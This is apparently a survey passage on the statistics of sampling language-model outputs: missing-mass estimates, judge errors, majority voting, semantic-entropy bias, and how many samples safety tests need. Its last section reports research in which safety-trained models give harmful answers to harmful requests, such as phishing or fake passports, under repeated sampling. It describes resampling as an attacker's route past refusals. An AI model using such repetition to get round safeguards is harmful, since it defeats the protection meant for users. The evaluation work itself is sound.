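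The Good–Turing estimate is a poor way to rule out a rare failure. The estimate is zero whenever no group appears exactly once, which happens in 42% of draws of ten painkiller responses. The dangerous dose is missing from nearly all of those draws. When all ten responses fall into one group, the estimate is zero, but the zero-failure bound allows a failure rate of up to 26%.

Favaro and Naulet prove that no formula for estimating the missing mass is guaranteed to come within, say, 50% of the true value for every distribution. A hundred responses will usually look the same whether the missing mass is one in a thousand or one in a million. Assuming something about how quickly the probabilities of rarer groups fall off can improve the estimate, but the assumption is hard to check with a small sample. Colombi and colleagues add that the missing mass is only a total, so the same figure can describe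 a single fairly common group or thousands of very rare ones.

The estimate also depends on how the judge groups the responses. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that putting paraphrases in separate groups creates extra groups that appear only once, which inflates the estimate. In an extreme case from the translation experiment described earlier, counting exact wordings would give an estimated missing mass of 100% for the sentences whose 1,000 translations were all different.

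### Failures the judge overlooks

So far a clean sample has meant one with no failures in it, but what the tester actually has is a sample in which the judge found none. Let r be the share of failures that the judge catches, usually called its recall or sensitivity. If we ignore false alarms, the chance that a response is a failure and gets flagged is r × p. A run without flags therefore limits r × p, and the limit on p itself is

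(1 − 0.05^(1/k)) / r.

If a judge flags no failures in 100 samples, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3.0% when the judge is perfect, 3.7% when it catches 80% of failures, and 15% when it catches 20%. If the judge catches none, the result puts no limit on the failure rate.

This last case has happened in a commercial product. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality check flagged none of 100 test conversations, which would suggest a defect rate below about 3%. People who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. The check reacted only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A language model also scored the conversations and noted a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220, but the developers had not connected its scores to the check.

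A tester therefore needs to know r before relying on a clean run. The tester can measure it directly by giving the judge responses that people have already identified as failures. If the failure is rare, there may be few such responses, and the ones the tester finds or writes may be easier to spot than those the model would produce.

### False alarms

False alarms matter little when the judge flags no responses. They become a serious problem when a tester draws a very large sample to find a rare failure. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and the judge catches every failure but also flags 1 in 1,000 harmless responses. Out of a million responses, it flags 100 real failures and about 1,000 harmless responses. Only about 9% of the flags are real, and the flag rate is about eleven times the true failure rate.

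In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe this problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels posts to measure how often users see forbidden content. They note that when the true rate and the false-alarm rate are both 1 in 1,000, about half of the flags are false. A judge that misses 10% of violations lowers the measured rate by only about a tenth. They therefore write the labelling prompts mainly to limit false alarms.

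It is possible to correct for a judge's errors if their rates are known. With f for the false-alarm rate,

flag rate = r × p + f × (1 − p), so p = (flag rate − f) / (r − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimate from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language-model judges. In the example, where the flag rate is about 11 in 10,000, f is 10 in 10,000 and r is 1, the formula recovers the true rate of 1 in 10,000.

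However, the correction needs a very accurate value of f. If the tester believes f is 11 in 10,000 instead of 10, the corrected failure rate falls to zero, and at 9 it doubles. Measuring f to within about 10% takes around 100 false alarms, and so around 100,000 responses known to be harmless. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when r − f is small. For a judge that flags 30% of failures and 20% of harmless responses, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate moves the estimate of p by ten points. The formula doesn't help with a clean run either, because a flag rate of zero gives an estimate of zero or less.

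For rare failures, it is usually better to have a person check every flag. In the example, this means reading 1,100 responses instead of a million, and it removes the false alarms without estimating f. To find failures the judge missed, the person also has to read some of the unflagged responses, and the zero-failure bound applies to those too. If 1,000 unflagged responses contain no failure, up to 0.3% of the rest could still be failures, which is thirty times the rate the tester was trying to measure.

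## When does a vote over a few samples pick the wrong answer?

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, returns the most common answer among k samples. Researchers mostly use it on questions with a short final answer, such as mathematics problems, and count two responses as the same if their final answers match, even if their reasoning differs. With few samples, the winning answer is often not the model's most probable one.

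Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the leading one with probability 0.6. A vote over three samples returns the leading answer if it appears at least twice, which has probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

The same kind of calculation shows that a vote returns the leading answer 68.3% of the time with 5 samples and 75.3% with 11. A single sample would return it 60% of the time, so going from one sample to five adds about eight percentage points. Reaching 95% takes about 65 samples.

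### Absent or outvoted

A model's most probable answer can lose a vote because it never appears in the sample, or because another answer appears more often. Suppose a model is asked when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and it answers 1932 with probability 0.40, 1930 with 0.35 and 1923 with 0.25 (invented numbers). If we draw five samples, 1932 is absent 7.8% of the time. It gets at least three votes and wins outright 31.7% of the time, and it ties with another year at two votes each 25.2% of the time. If the software breaks ties at random, the vote returns 1932 in 44.3% of cases, barely more often than a single sample would.

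| Samples | 1932 absent | 1932 present but beaten | Vote returns 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 47.9% | 44.3% |
| 25 | under 0.001% | about 43% | about 57% |
| 100 | under 0.001% | about 29% | about 71% |

The chance that 1932 is missing from the samples is the miss probability from earlier, which falls quickly as k grows. The chance that 1932 is outvoted falls slowly, and it takes about 800 samples for the vote to return 1932 with 95% probability.

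### The top-two gap

The vote needs many samples to be reliable here because 1932 and 1930 are almost equally probable. The top-two gap, Δ, is the probability of the most probable group minus that of the second most probable group. In this example, Δ is 0.05.

After k samples, the leading answer is ahead by kΔ votes on average, but the random variation in that lead grows only with the square root of k. A vote becomes reliable once the average lead is well above this variation, so the k needed is proportional to 1/Δ². Halving Δ therefore quadruples the number of samples needed.

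*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a short proof of an upper limit on the error. For each rival answer, it scores a sample +1 if it gives the leading answer, −1 if it gives the rival and 0 otherwise. The average score is at least Δ, and the rival can only catch up if the total score is zero or less. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent values strays from its expected value, limits the chance of that to e^(−kΔ²/2). Adding up the M − 1 rivals gives

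chance that the vote misses the leading answer ≤ (M − 1) × e^(−kΔ²/2).

To keep this below a chosen level d, a tester needs k = 2 ln((M − 1)/d) / Δ² samples. The table compares k with the number of samples a vote between two answers actually needs.

| Probabilities | Gap | Samples for a 95% reliable vote (approx.) | Samples the bound asks for (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.4 | 15 | 38 |
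| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.2 | 65 | 150 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.1 | 270 | 600 |
| 0.525 and 0.475 | 0.05 | 1,080 | 2,400 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.02 | 6,800 | 15,000 |

The bound never understates the error, but it is too loose to be of much use for a handful of samples. For five samples and two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it allows an error rate of up to 90%, while the true rate is 32%.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, prove a tighter version that replaces Δ²/2 with (√p₁ − √p₂)², where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the leading answer and a rival. For the bridge question, it gives about 1,800 samples instead of 2,950. It also shows that the number of samples needed depends on the two probabilities as well as the gap between them. A gap of 0.05 is easier to detect between answers with probabilities 0.10 and 0.05 than between 0.40 and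 0.35, because the counts of rarer answers vary less from one set of samples to the next. If the remaining responses are scattered over very rare answers, about 160 samples are enough for the first pair, compared with 800 for the second.

An answer is more likely to win a vote when the other responses are split among many different answers. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that an answer given only 20% of the time can win if the other responses all differ. With ten samples and random tie-breaking, that answer would win about 65% of the time.

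In the worst case, even the best rule doesn't need many fewer samples than counting votes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BARS*, consider two models that give the same two answers with the probabilities swapped, for example 0.525 and 0.475. Each sample is almost as likely under one model as under the other, so it carries little information about which answer leads. They prove that any rule with an error of at most δ on both models needs, on average, at least a constant times ln(1/δ)/Δ² samples. The upper and lower limits grow in the same way as the gap shrinks, though the constants differ. In their simulations, where the two leading answers shared 80% of the probability, a vote over 200 samples was wrong 21% to 33% of the time when the gap was 0.05 or less.

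Far fewer samples are enough if a scorer can identify the correct answer when it appears, because the answer then has to appear only once. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that with a perfect scorer the number needed grows only as 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap in probability between the correct answer and the next most likely one. If the correct answer has probability 0.525, five samples contain it 97.6% of the time, whereas a vote needs about 1,080 samples to be 95% reliable.

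Real scorers help much less than a perfect selector would. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) compared ways of choosing among five answers from GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, an American high-school mathematics competition. A perfect selector would have scored 91.0%. Voting scored 85.4%, more than any of the reward models (models trained to score responses) or language-model judges it tested. On some other combinations of model and test, the best scorers roughly matched the vote.

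### Choosing the most typical response

Voting fails when nearly every response is different, as with translations or summaries. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding handles such cases by scoring how similar each of k sampled responses is to the others and returning the one with the highest average similarity. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) shows that majority voting is the special case in which the similarity is 1 for matching final answers and 0 otherwise.

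Suppose five responses say to roast potatoes for 40, 42, 45, 90 and 90 minutes. A vote returns 90. If similarity means closeness in minutes, picking the response most similar to the others returns 45, which has the smallest total distance from the other four. Which result is better depends on whether a near miss is nearly as good as an exact match, so choosing a similarity score, like choosing how to group responses for a vote, requires judging which differences matter.

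The best response may not be in the sample. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, convert each response into a structure such as a set or a graph, then build the structure that is closest on average to the samples. For sets, this means keeping every item that appears in at least half of the responses. If three responses to "Which oceans border the USA?" are "Pacific and Atlantic", "Pacific and Arctic" and "Atlantic and Arctic", the method returns all three oceans, although no single response listed them all.

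Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, study how quickly the chosen output improves with more samples. They measure regret, the difference in average similarity to human-written responses between the best possible output and the chosen one. One term in their upper limit on regret falls roughly as 1/√k, where k is the number of samples, so doubling k cuts that term by about 30%, and halving the term takes four times as many samples. Another term measures how far the model's distribution is from that of human writers, and it doesn't shrink as k grows.

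The rate is more useful than the limit itself. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the 95% limit is above 1 for 100 samples and about 0.25 for 1,000, even without the model term and with the smallest embedding (a list of numbers representing a text) that the theorem covers. The proof also assumes that the similarity score is a product of two embeddings, which isn't true of some leading measures of translation quality.

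Regret is also a less strict measure than the error rate of a vote. If similarity means an exact match and the model's own probabilities are the standard, returning 1930 instead of 1932 gives a regret of only 0.05. That makes sense if the two responses are almost equally good, but only one year is correct.

### When the most probable answer is wrong

More samples make a vote less accurate when the model's most probable answer is wrong. If the model gives the wrong answer with probability 0.6, a single sample is correct 40% of the time, but a vote is correct 35.2% of the time with 3 samples, 31.7% with 5, 24.7% with 11 and about 2% with 101.

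*A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) separates the two kinds of error with a formula. If a tester uses an answer's share of the samples as an estimate of whether it is correct, the expected squared error is

p(1 − p)/k + (p − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The first part is sampling error and shrinks as k grows. The second is model error, which depends only on the model. For a correct answer with p = 0.4, the sampling error is 0.048 with 5 samples and 0.0024 with 100, but the model error stays at 0.36.

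*Which Answers Agree?* (2026) stresses that a model's accuracy alone doesn't predict how well it will do in a vote. Suppose two models each answer a question correctly 40% of the time. If the first gives the same wrong answer whenever it is wrong, its vote converges on that answer, while the second's vote converges on the correct answer if its mistakes are all different. To predict the effect of voting, an evaluator therefore has to record which answers agree as well as which are correct.

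Voting can lower accuracy on most questions in a test while raising the average. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers from each of two small models to all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. A vote over 64 answers was less likely to be correct than a single answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained a lot. Some of the losses were tiny, but the worst were 46 and 47 percentage points. These are weak models on a hard test, so their most probable answer is often wrong.

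Better reasoning can also make the remaining mistakes harder for a vote to overcome. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared models with their reasoning mode on and off, using 74,944 samples from five tests. In all ten comparisons, two independent wrong answers to a question were more likely to match with reasoning on. A correct answer that appears in 20% of samples can win the vote if the wrong answers differ from each other, but it loses if most of them agree. Giving more weight to responses the model seemed confident in didn't beat plain voting in any of 280 combinations of weighting method, test and model, after correction for the number of comparisons.

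### What infinitely many votes would achieve

With infinitely many samples, a vote always returns the most probable answer, so its accuracy on a test is the share of questions for which that answer is correct. Komiyama and colleagues estimated this accuracy for eleven open models released in 2025, using at least 80 answers per problem. They also measured the accuracy of votes over five answers for three of the models.

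| Model and test | One answer | Five votes | Infinite votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2025 | 74.4% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2024 | 78.0% | 88.1% | 90.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GPQA Diamond | 64.2% | 70.1% | 72.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning, AIME 2025 | 64.3% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning, AIME 2024 | 72.9% | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, AIME 2025 | 85.8% | 88.8% | 90.0% |

In these six cases, five votes gave between about half and 84% of the possible improvement. This is much better than one might expect from the earlier calculations for close races, because many problems have a clear leading answer and five votes are enough to identify it. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) likewise found that voting accuracy levels off sooner for more accurate models and later at higher temperatures.

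The limits are estimates too. When two answers are nearly tied, 80 samples can easily put the wrong one first, and doing so on a single AIME problem can change the estimated limit by 3.3 percentage points.

On AIME 2025, voting over infinitely many samples would raise GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on 22 of the 30 problems. It would lower accuracy on two, where the model sometimes gave the correct answer but more often gave a particular wrong one. On another problem, none of the model's 85 answers was correct. The outcome depended on how common each wrong answer was, as well as how common the correct one was. GPT-OSS-20B gave the correct answer to one problem only 20% of the time, but it was still the most common answer. Phi-4-reasoning gave the correct answer to another problem 28% of the time, but a wrong answer was more common, so a larger vote would be more likely to pick that wrong answer.

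## Why do uncertainty estimates come out too low with few samples?

Systems that abstain when a model seems unsure usually rely on semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced. It is zero when every response falls into one group, and it grows as the responses spread over more groups:

semantic entropy = −(the sum of p × ln p over all response groups).

The painkiller question has group probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.13 and 0.02, so the four terms are 0.306, 0.347, 0.265 and 0.078, which add up to about 1.00. The highest possible value for four groups is 1.39, which occurs when all four are equally likely.

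A tester who doesn't know the probabilities can calculate a plug-in estimate by using the sample frequencies in the formula. Suppose five samples contain four correct doses and one referral to a pharmacist, a result that occurs 16% of the time. The frequencies are 0.8 and 0.2, so the estimate is 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50, half the true value. The refusal and the dangerous dose add nothing to the estimate because they didn't appear in the samples.

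A draw can also give too high a value. Two correct doses and one response from each of the other groups give 1.33. Low values are more common, though, and the average over all possible draws is below the true entropy:

| Samples | Average plug-in estimate (true value 1.00) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.98 |

### Where the bias comes from

Missing groups explain only part of the shortfall. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, so its entropy is 0.693. Five samples can't split evenly. The closest split, three to two, gives 0.673, and every other split gives less, so an estimate from five samples is always too low.

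Entropy estimated from sample frequencies is too low on average for any model that has more than one response group. Entropy is highest when the probabilities are even, and chance tends to make the frequencies in a sample less even than the true probabilities. Because entropy is a concave function, the average entropy of many samples can't exceed the entropy of their average frequencies, which match the true probabilities.

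When every group appears many times in the sample, the plug-in estimate of entropy is too low by about (M − 1)/(2k), where M is the number of groups and k is the number of samples. For the painkiller question with ten samples, this formula gives 0.15, which happens to match the table even though the dangerous dose rarely appears. The shortfall can be much larger when there are more groups than samples, because the estimate can never exceed ln k, which is 2.30 for ten samples. A model that spreads its responses evenly over 100 groups has an entropy of 4.61, so an estimate from ten samples can be at most half the true value.

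Low estimates matter when a system uses them to decide whether to answer, for example by answering if the estimate is below 0.6 and abstaining otherwise. If this system calculated uncertainty from the true probabilities, it would always abstain on the painkiller question. Instead, it answers 35% of the time with five samples and 11% of the time with ten. Random variation would cause some of these mistakes even without bias, but the bias adds to them.

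The developer can lower the threshold to compensate, but the right threshold depends on the number of samples, k. If a company sets its threshold using ten samples and later switches to five to save money, its system will answer more often.

### Correcting for groups that did not appear

McCabe and colleagues measured the shortfall by comparing estimates from ten samples with a reference value from 100 samples. They tested five open models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters on four sets of questions. One set, BioASQ, contains biomedical questions with up to 15 reference answers each. For another, they had GPT-4 Turbo generate questions with several right answers, such as naming a piece by Beethoven, and kept 131 of them.

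The reference weighted each group by the probabilities the model assigned to the sampled responses. Using these probabilities doesn't remove the bias, because groups missing from the sample still count as zero. With equally small samples, both methods gave estimates that were about equally low.

Their correction builds on one that the ecologists Chao and Shen published in 2003 for measuring the diversity of species. It has three steps, shown here for the draw with four correct doses and one referral:

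1. Estimate the coverage, which is the total probability of the groups that have appeared. One group appeared exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 1/5 and the coverage is 0.8.
2. Multiply each frequency by the coverage. The 0.8 becomes 0.64 and the 0.2 becomes 0.16, which leaves 0.20 for unseen groups.
3. Calculate each group's term in the entropy formula from its reduced probability q, and divide it by 1 − (1 − q)^k, the chance that such a group appears in the sample at all.

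The last step barely changes the term for the correct dose, from 0.286 to 0.287. It raises the referral's term from 0.29 to 0.50 because a group with probability 0.16 appears in only 58% of draws of five, so the term for one that does appear is increased to account for similar groups that didn't. The correction raises the entropy estimate from 0.50 to 0.79, and the true value is 1.00.

The Good–Turing estimate has two weaknesses. It puts coverage at 100% if no group appears exactly once, and at zero if every sample falls into its own group, in which case the formula breaks down. McCabe and colleagues therefore add a second estimate of the number of groups. It uses a small model's probabilities that each response implies each of the others, so two responses can count as partly the same. They then calculate coverage by dividing the number of groups seen by the larger of the two estimates.

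In the example, the Good–Turing estimate corresponds to 2/0.8 = 2.5 groups. If the second estimate were 3, the coverage would fall to 2/3 and the corrected entropy would rise to 0.87. (This treats the share of groups seen as if it were the share of probability seen. The two can differ a lot, since the two groups in this draw are half of the groups but have 85% of the probability.)

The table shows the mean squared error against the 100-sample reference for one of the models, Gemma-2 with 9 billion parameters.

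| Question set | Plug-in | Good–Turing correction | With the second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Questions with several right answers | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| BioASQ | 1.64 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The full correction had the lowest error in all 20 combinations of model and question set, and removed about a third to two thirds of the plug-in estimate's squared error. The remaining error is large. On BioASQ, the root-mean-square error fell from 1.28 to 0.88. For comparison, the plug-in estimate from ten samples can't exceed 2.30.

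The Good–Turing correction can also make the estimate too high. Suppose a model gives one answer 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, so its entropy is 0.06. About one in eleven samples of ten answers will contain the rare answer exactly once. For such a sample, the plug-in estimate is 0.33, and the correction raises it to 0.53. McCabe and colleagues found three questions of this kind, where the corrected value was about ten times the reference.

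The 100-sample reference may itself be too low. McCabe and colleagues chose 100 samples because the distribution had stopped changing much well before that point, but this can happen while many very rare groups are still missing. For example, if a model gives one answer 95% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over 50 others, its entropy is 0.39. A typical draw of 100 contains about five of the rare answers, once each, and gives an estimate of 0.28. The ten-sample estimates could therefore have larger errors than the table shows.

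### Entropy that keeps rising

For some tasks, even 50 samples are too few for the estimate to level off. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, sampled formal specifications for 161 programming tasks and grouped those with the same meaning. They measured entropy in bits, which makes the values about 44% higher than with natural logarithms. The mean was 1.44 bits with 5 samples, 2.84 with 30 and 3.17 with 50. (They left out failed attempts, so the number of usable specifications was sometimes lower.)

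Thirty samples was chosen as a practical compromise, since going from 30 to 50 added only 0.33 bits to the mean entropy estimate. If the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/k from 30 samples onwards, where k is the number of samples, a rough extrapolation puts the true mean at about 3.7 bits. It is probably higher, because the shortfall shrinks more slowly than that while many groups are still unseen. Five samples would then show less than 40% of the true entropy.

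### A missing mass that agrees with itself

The Good–Turing estimate uses only the number of groups seen exactly once. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, use the frequencies of all the groups. They start with a guess m for the missing mass, multiply each observed frequency f by 1 − m, and divide m equally among an estimated number u of unseen groups. This gives a complete set of probabilities, from which they calculate the expected missing mass with the formula from earlier, the sum of p(1 − p)^k:

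the sum of (1 − m)f × (1 − (1 − m)f)^k over the groups seen, plus m × (1 − m/u)^k.

The estimate is the value of m for which this formula returns m. For the draw with four correct doses and one referral, suppose u is set to its true value, 2. A guess of 0.10 for m returns 0.145, so the guess is too low, and a guess of 0.25 returns 0.20, so that guess is too high. The guess and the result match at about 0.18, which is closer to the true missing mass of 0.15 than the Good–Turing estimate of 0.20.

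SENECA then uses 1 − m as the coverage in the same correction as before. In this example the entropy is 0.78, almost the same as with Good–Turing. The difference matters more when no group appears exactly once, because SENECA still gives a missing mass above zero if at least two groups have appeared.

McCabe and Huang tested SENECA on 72 artificial distributions with ten samples each. When 20 to 50 groups were equally likely, the typical error was 1.39 for the plug-in estimate, 0.73 for the Good–Turing correction and 0.49 for SENECA. When a few groups were common and the rest much rarer, the errors were 0.81, 0.57 and 0.56, so SENECA had almost no advantage over the Good–Turing correction. Many prompts probably produce responses distributed this way. With ten groups or fewer, the methods' errors were closer together, and an older estimator was sometimes slightly better.

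When all the samples fall into one group, both SENECA and the Good–Turing correction still estimate an entropy of zero. A system that abstains at high entropy would therefore treat these responses as its most certain. Yet after ten matching responses, a second group could still have a probability of up to 26% (the 95% upper limit), which would mean an entropy of 0.57.

### When the grouping is unreliable

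The calculations so far assume that the judge groups the responses correctly. Putting paraphrases in separate groups raises the entropy estimate, and merging different answers lowers it. An estimate from real responses can therefore be too high overall, even though the plug-in formula is biased downward.

Two results from October 2026 show how much a poor judge limits any method. In *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy from Weak Pairwise Judgments*, Yu and Liu (2026) consider a judge that compares responses in pairs. It labels two responses equivalent with probability q if they differ in meaning and q + Δ if they match. For example, a very weak judge might label 50% of differing pairs and 60% of matching pairs equivalent, so Δ is 0.1. The tester knows both rates and knows that there are at most M groups.

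They study judges so weak that kΔ² is close to zero, which means that even all the comparisons involving one response say little about its group. The accuracy of the best possible estimate then depends on

N = k^M × Δ^(2M − 2).

With four groups, ten samples and a Δ of 0.1, N is only 0.01, but no method can reliably estimate the entropy unless N is well above 1. The best achievable squared error falls as 1/N if no group is rare, but only as 1/N^(1/s) if up to s groups may be rare, where s is at least 2. Ignoring constant factors, when N is 100 the typical error is about 0.1 with no rare groups, 0.32 with two and 0.46 with three. Rare groups make the entropy harder to estimate because a small change in their probabilities changes the entropy a lot but hardly affects the pattern of verdicts.

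Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, allow the judge to confuse some meanings more often than others, as a real judge would. If the judge has the same error rates for every pair of meanings, a reliable estimate requires k³Δ⁴ to be large. If the error rates depend on the pair, it requires at least that k⁴Δ⁶ be large, and for some judges that k⁵Δ⁸ be large. With k = 50 samples and Δ = 0.1, these quantities are 12.5, 6.3 and 3.1.

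The last requirement applies when two distributions with different entropies produce the same average patterns of verdicts among any four responses, so distinguishing them requires patterns among five. This held for about three quarters of the judges randomly sampled from the class analysed.

These limits matter less for a good judge. The small model that Kuhn and colleagues used as a judge was right more than 90% of the time, so its Δ was probably far too large for this theory to apply to ten samples. For short factual answers, missing groups are likely to be the bigger problem. The limits matter more for long answers that are hard to compare. The theory also makes the tester's job easier by assuming that the tester knows the judge's error rates and that the judge's errors are independent.

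### Can a biased score still rank answers well?

A system that only needs to find the answers most likely to be wrong can use a biased uncertainty score, as long as wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. Subtracting the same amount from every score wouldn't change the AUROC.

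McCabe and Huang tested five corrected estimators on five open models and six question sets. All five had a higher average AUROC than the plug-in estimate, but their averages differed by at most about 0.00055. The estimators differed widely in accuracy on artificial distributions, but this had almost no effect on how well they ranked real answers.

McCabe and colleagues had earlier ranked eleven uncertainty measures by how well they detected wrong answers. Allowing for statistical error, the plug-in estimate and the Good–Turing correction both came between seventh and eleventh, although the correction estimated entropy much better. Their full correction came fourth or fifth. The second estimate of the number of groups, used on its own, came between first and third. The improvement therefore seems to come from measuring how similar the responses are rather than from removing the bias.

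The bias varies between prompts and can reverse their order, but this isn't always harmful. Suppose a model splits evenly between two answers on one prompt. On another, it gives one answer 90% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over 100 others. The true entropies are 0.69 and 0.79, but the average plug-in estimates from five samples are 0.58 and 0.24. If the 90% answer is correct, the second prompt is much less likely to get a wrong answer, so the biased estimates rank the two prompts by risk of error better than the true entropies would.

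Small samples also produce many ties. The plug-in estimate from five samples can take only seven values, and it is zero for every prompt whose five responses agree. If the model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, the prompt still scores zero about a third of the time, the same as a prompt where the model always gives the same answer.

A low uncertainty score can also be misleading for reasons that more samples wouldn't fix. One task that Dai and colleagues studied is to check whether a word or any of its rotations appears inside another word, but the task description doesn't specify what should happen if the second word is empty. When a model wrote specifications in a standard notation, the 22 valid ones fell into nine groups, for an entropy of 1.51 nats. When it used a notation built for this task, eight of ten specifications followed one reading of the empty case.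 With another notation built for the task, all ten followed the opposite reading, so the entropy was zero. A tester who used only that notation would have concluded that the task was unambiguous.

Ilia and Aziz prefer to use the share of adequate responses in a sample, which, unlike the entropy estimate, has no bias if the judge is accurate. In the painkiller example, the share of responses giving sound help averages 0.85 at any sample size, though with five samples it is typically off by about 0.16. In their tests on older models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, this measure was better than semantic entropy at ranking right answers above wrong ones, including on unambiguous questions. However, they divided each entropy by its maximum for the number of groups seen, which gives ten different answers the same score as an even split between two, so the result may not carry over to semantic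 entropy in its usual form.

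## How much do safety tests miss with one or a few responses per prompt?

When a safety test draws one response to a harmful request and the model refuses, the prompt's failure probability (the chance that any one response is harmful) could still be several percent. Angell and colleagues measured how much such a test can miss by drawing 10,000 responses per prompt.

### Ten thousand responses per prompt

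The researchers used 313 harmful requests from the public test set StrongREJECT, such as one for help with an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. None of the requests contained a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around a model's refusals. Each of five open models with safety training answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1. A judge model scored every response from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted responses that scored 0.75 or more as harmful.

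| Model | Prompts with a harmful greedy response | Prompts with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 5 of the 313 prompts. In 10,000 samples, it responded harmfully at least once to about 230 of them.

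Most of these failures are too rare for an ordinary test to find. In a separate run, Llama-3.1-8B responded 100 times to each of 100 of the prompts and gave a harmful response to only 11 of them. A prompt that fails at least 1% of the time has at least a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 samples. So if those 100 prompts are typical, at most about 17% of prompts fail that often (0.11 / 0.63). The rest of the 74% fail less than 1% of the time, and three responses to such a prompt would have less than a 3% chance of revealing a failure.

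The number of samples also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied on greedy responses. With 100 samples per prompt, Llama gave harmful responses to 11% of prompts and Qwen to 17%. With 10,000 samples per prompt, Qwen looked safer, at 64% compared with Llama's 74%.

Two models can swap order like this when one fails fairly often on a few prompts and the other fails rarely on many. Suppose model A fails 5% of the time on a fifth of the prompts, model B fails 1 time in 2,000 on four fifths of the prompts, and neither fails on its other prompts. With 100 samples per prompt, a tester finds failures on 20% of prompts for A and 4% for B. With 10,000 samples per prompt, the figures are 20% and 79%. A still gives 25 times as many harmful responses overall, because its average failure rate is 1% and B's is 0.04%.

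The share of prompts with at least one harmful response is therefore a good measure of the risk from an attacker who repeats a request until it works. The average failure rate matters more for users who each ask once, and two models can rank differently on the two measures.

### Could the judge's mistakes explain the result?

A judge that wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 harmless responses has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless responses to a prompt. The figure for Qwen2.5-7B is almost exactly the same, so a model that never gave a harmful response could have produced it.

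Angell and colleagues report no error rate for their judge, a model that other researchers fine-tuned from the small Gemma-2B, though they acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. They print one response that scored 0.75, in which Llama-3.1-8B warns that making a fake passport is illegal and then starts to list the steps. That looks like a real failure, but one example is not enough to learn much about a rate of 1 in 10,000.

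Comparing the models gives some reassurance that the flags are not all false alarms. The same judge scored all five models, and it flagged at least one response from Olmo-3-7B for only 17.9% of prompts. If every one of those flags was false, the judge's false-alarm rate would be about 1 in 50,000 responses. At that rate, false alarms would also explain flags on about 18% of prompts for each of the other models. Flags on more than half of Llama-3.1-8B's prompts would remain unexplained, but on only about 9% of Phi-4's.

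However, the false-alarm rate may differ between models. A judge might always classify a one-line refusal correctly but sometimes misclassify a long answer that discusses the request before declining it, and some models write more of these long answers than others. The researchers could check for false alarms by reading the flagged responses to each prompt until they found one that was really harmful. For Llama-3.1-8B, this might take as few as 230 responses. False alarms affect the results from 100 samples much less, since a rate of 1 in 10,000 would flag only 1% of prompts.

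### What the majority label leaves out

Larsen also used the refusal study, which drew 20 responses per prompt, to work out how many responses a safety test should draw. Larsen recommends one response per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, more at higher temperatures, and ten when a test mixes temperatures.

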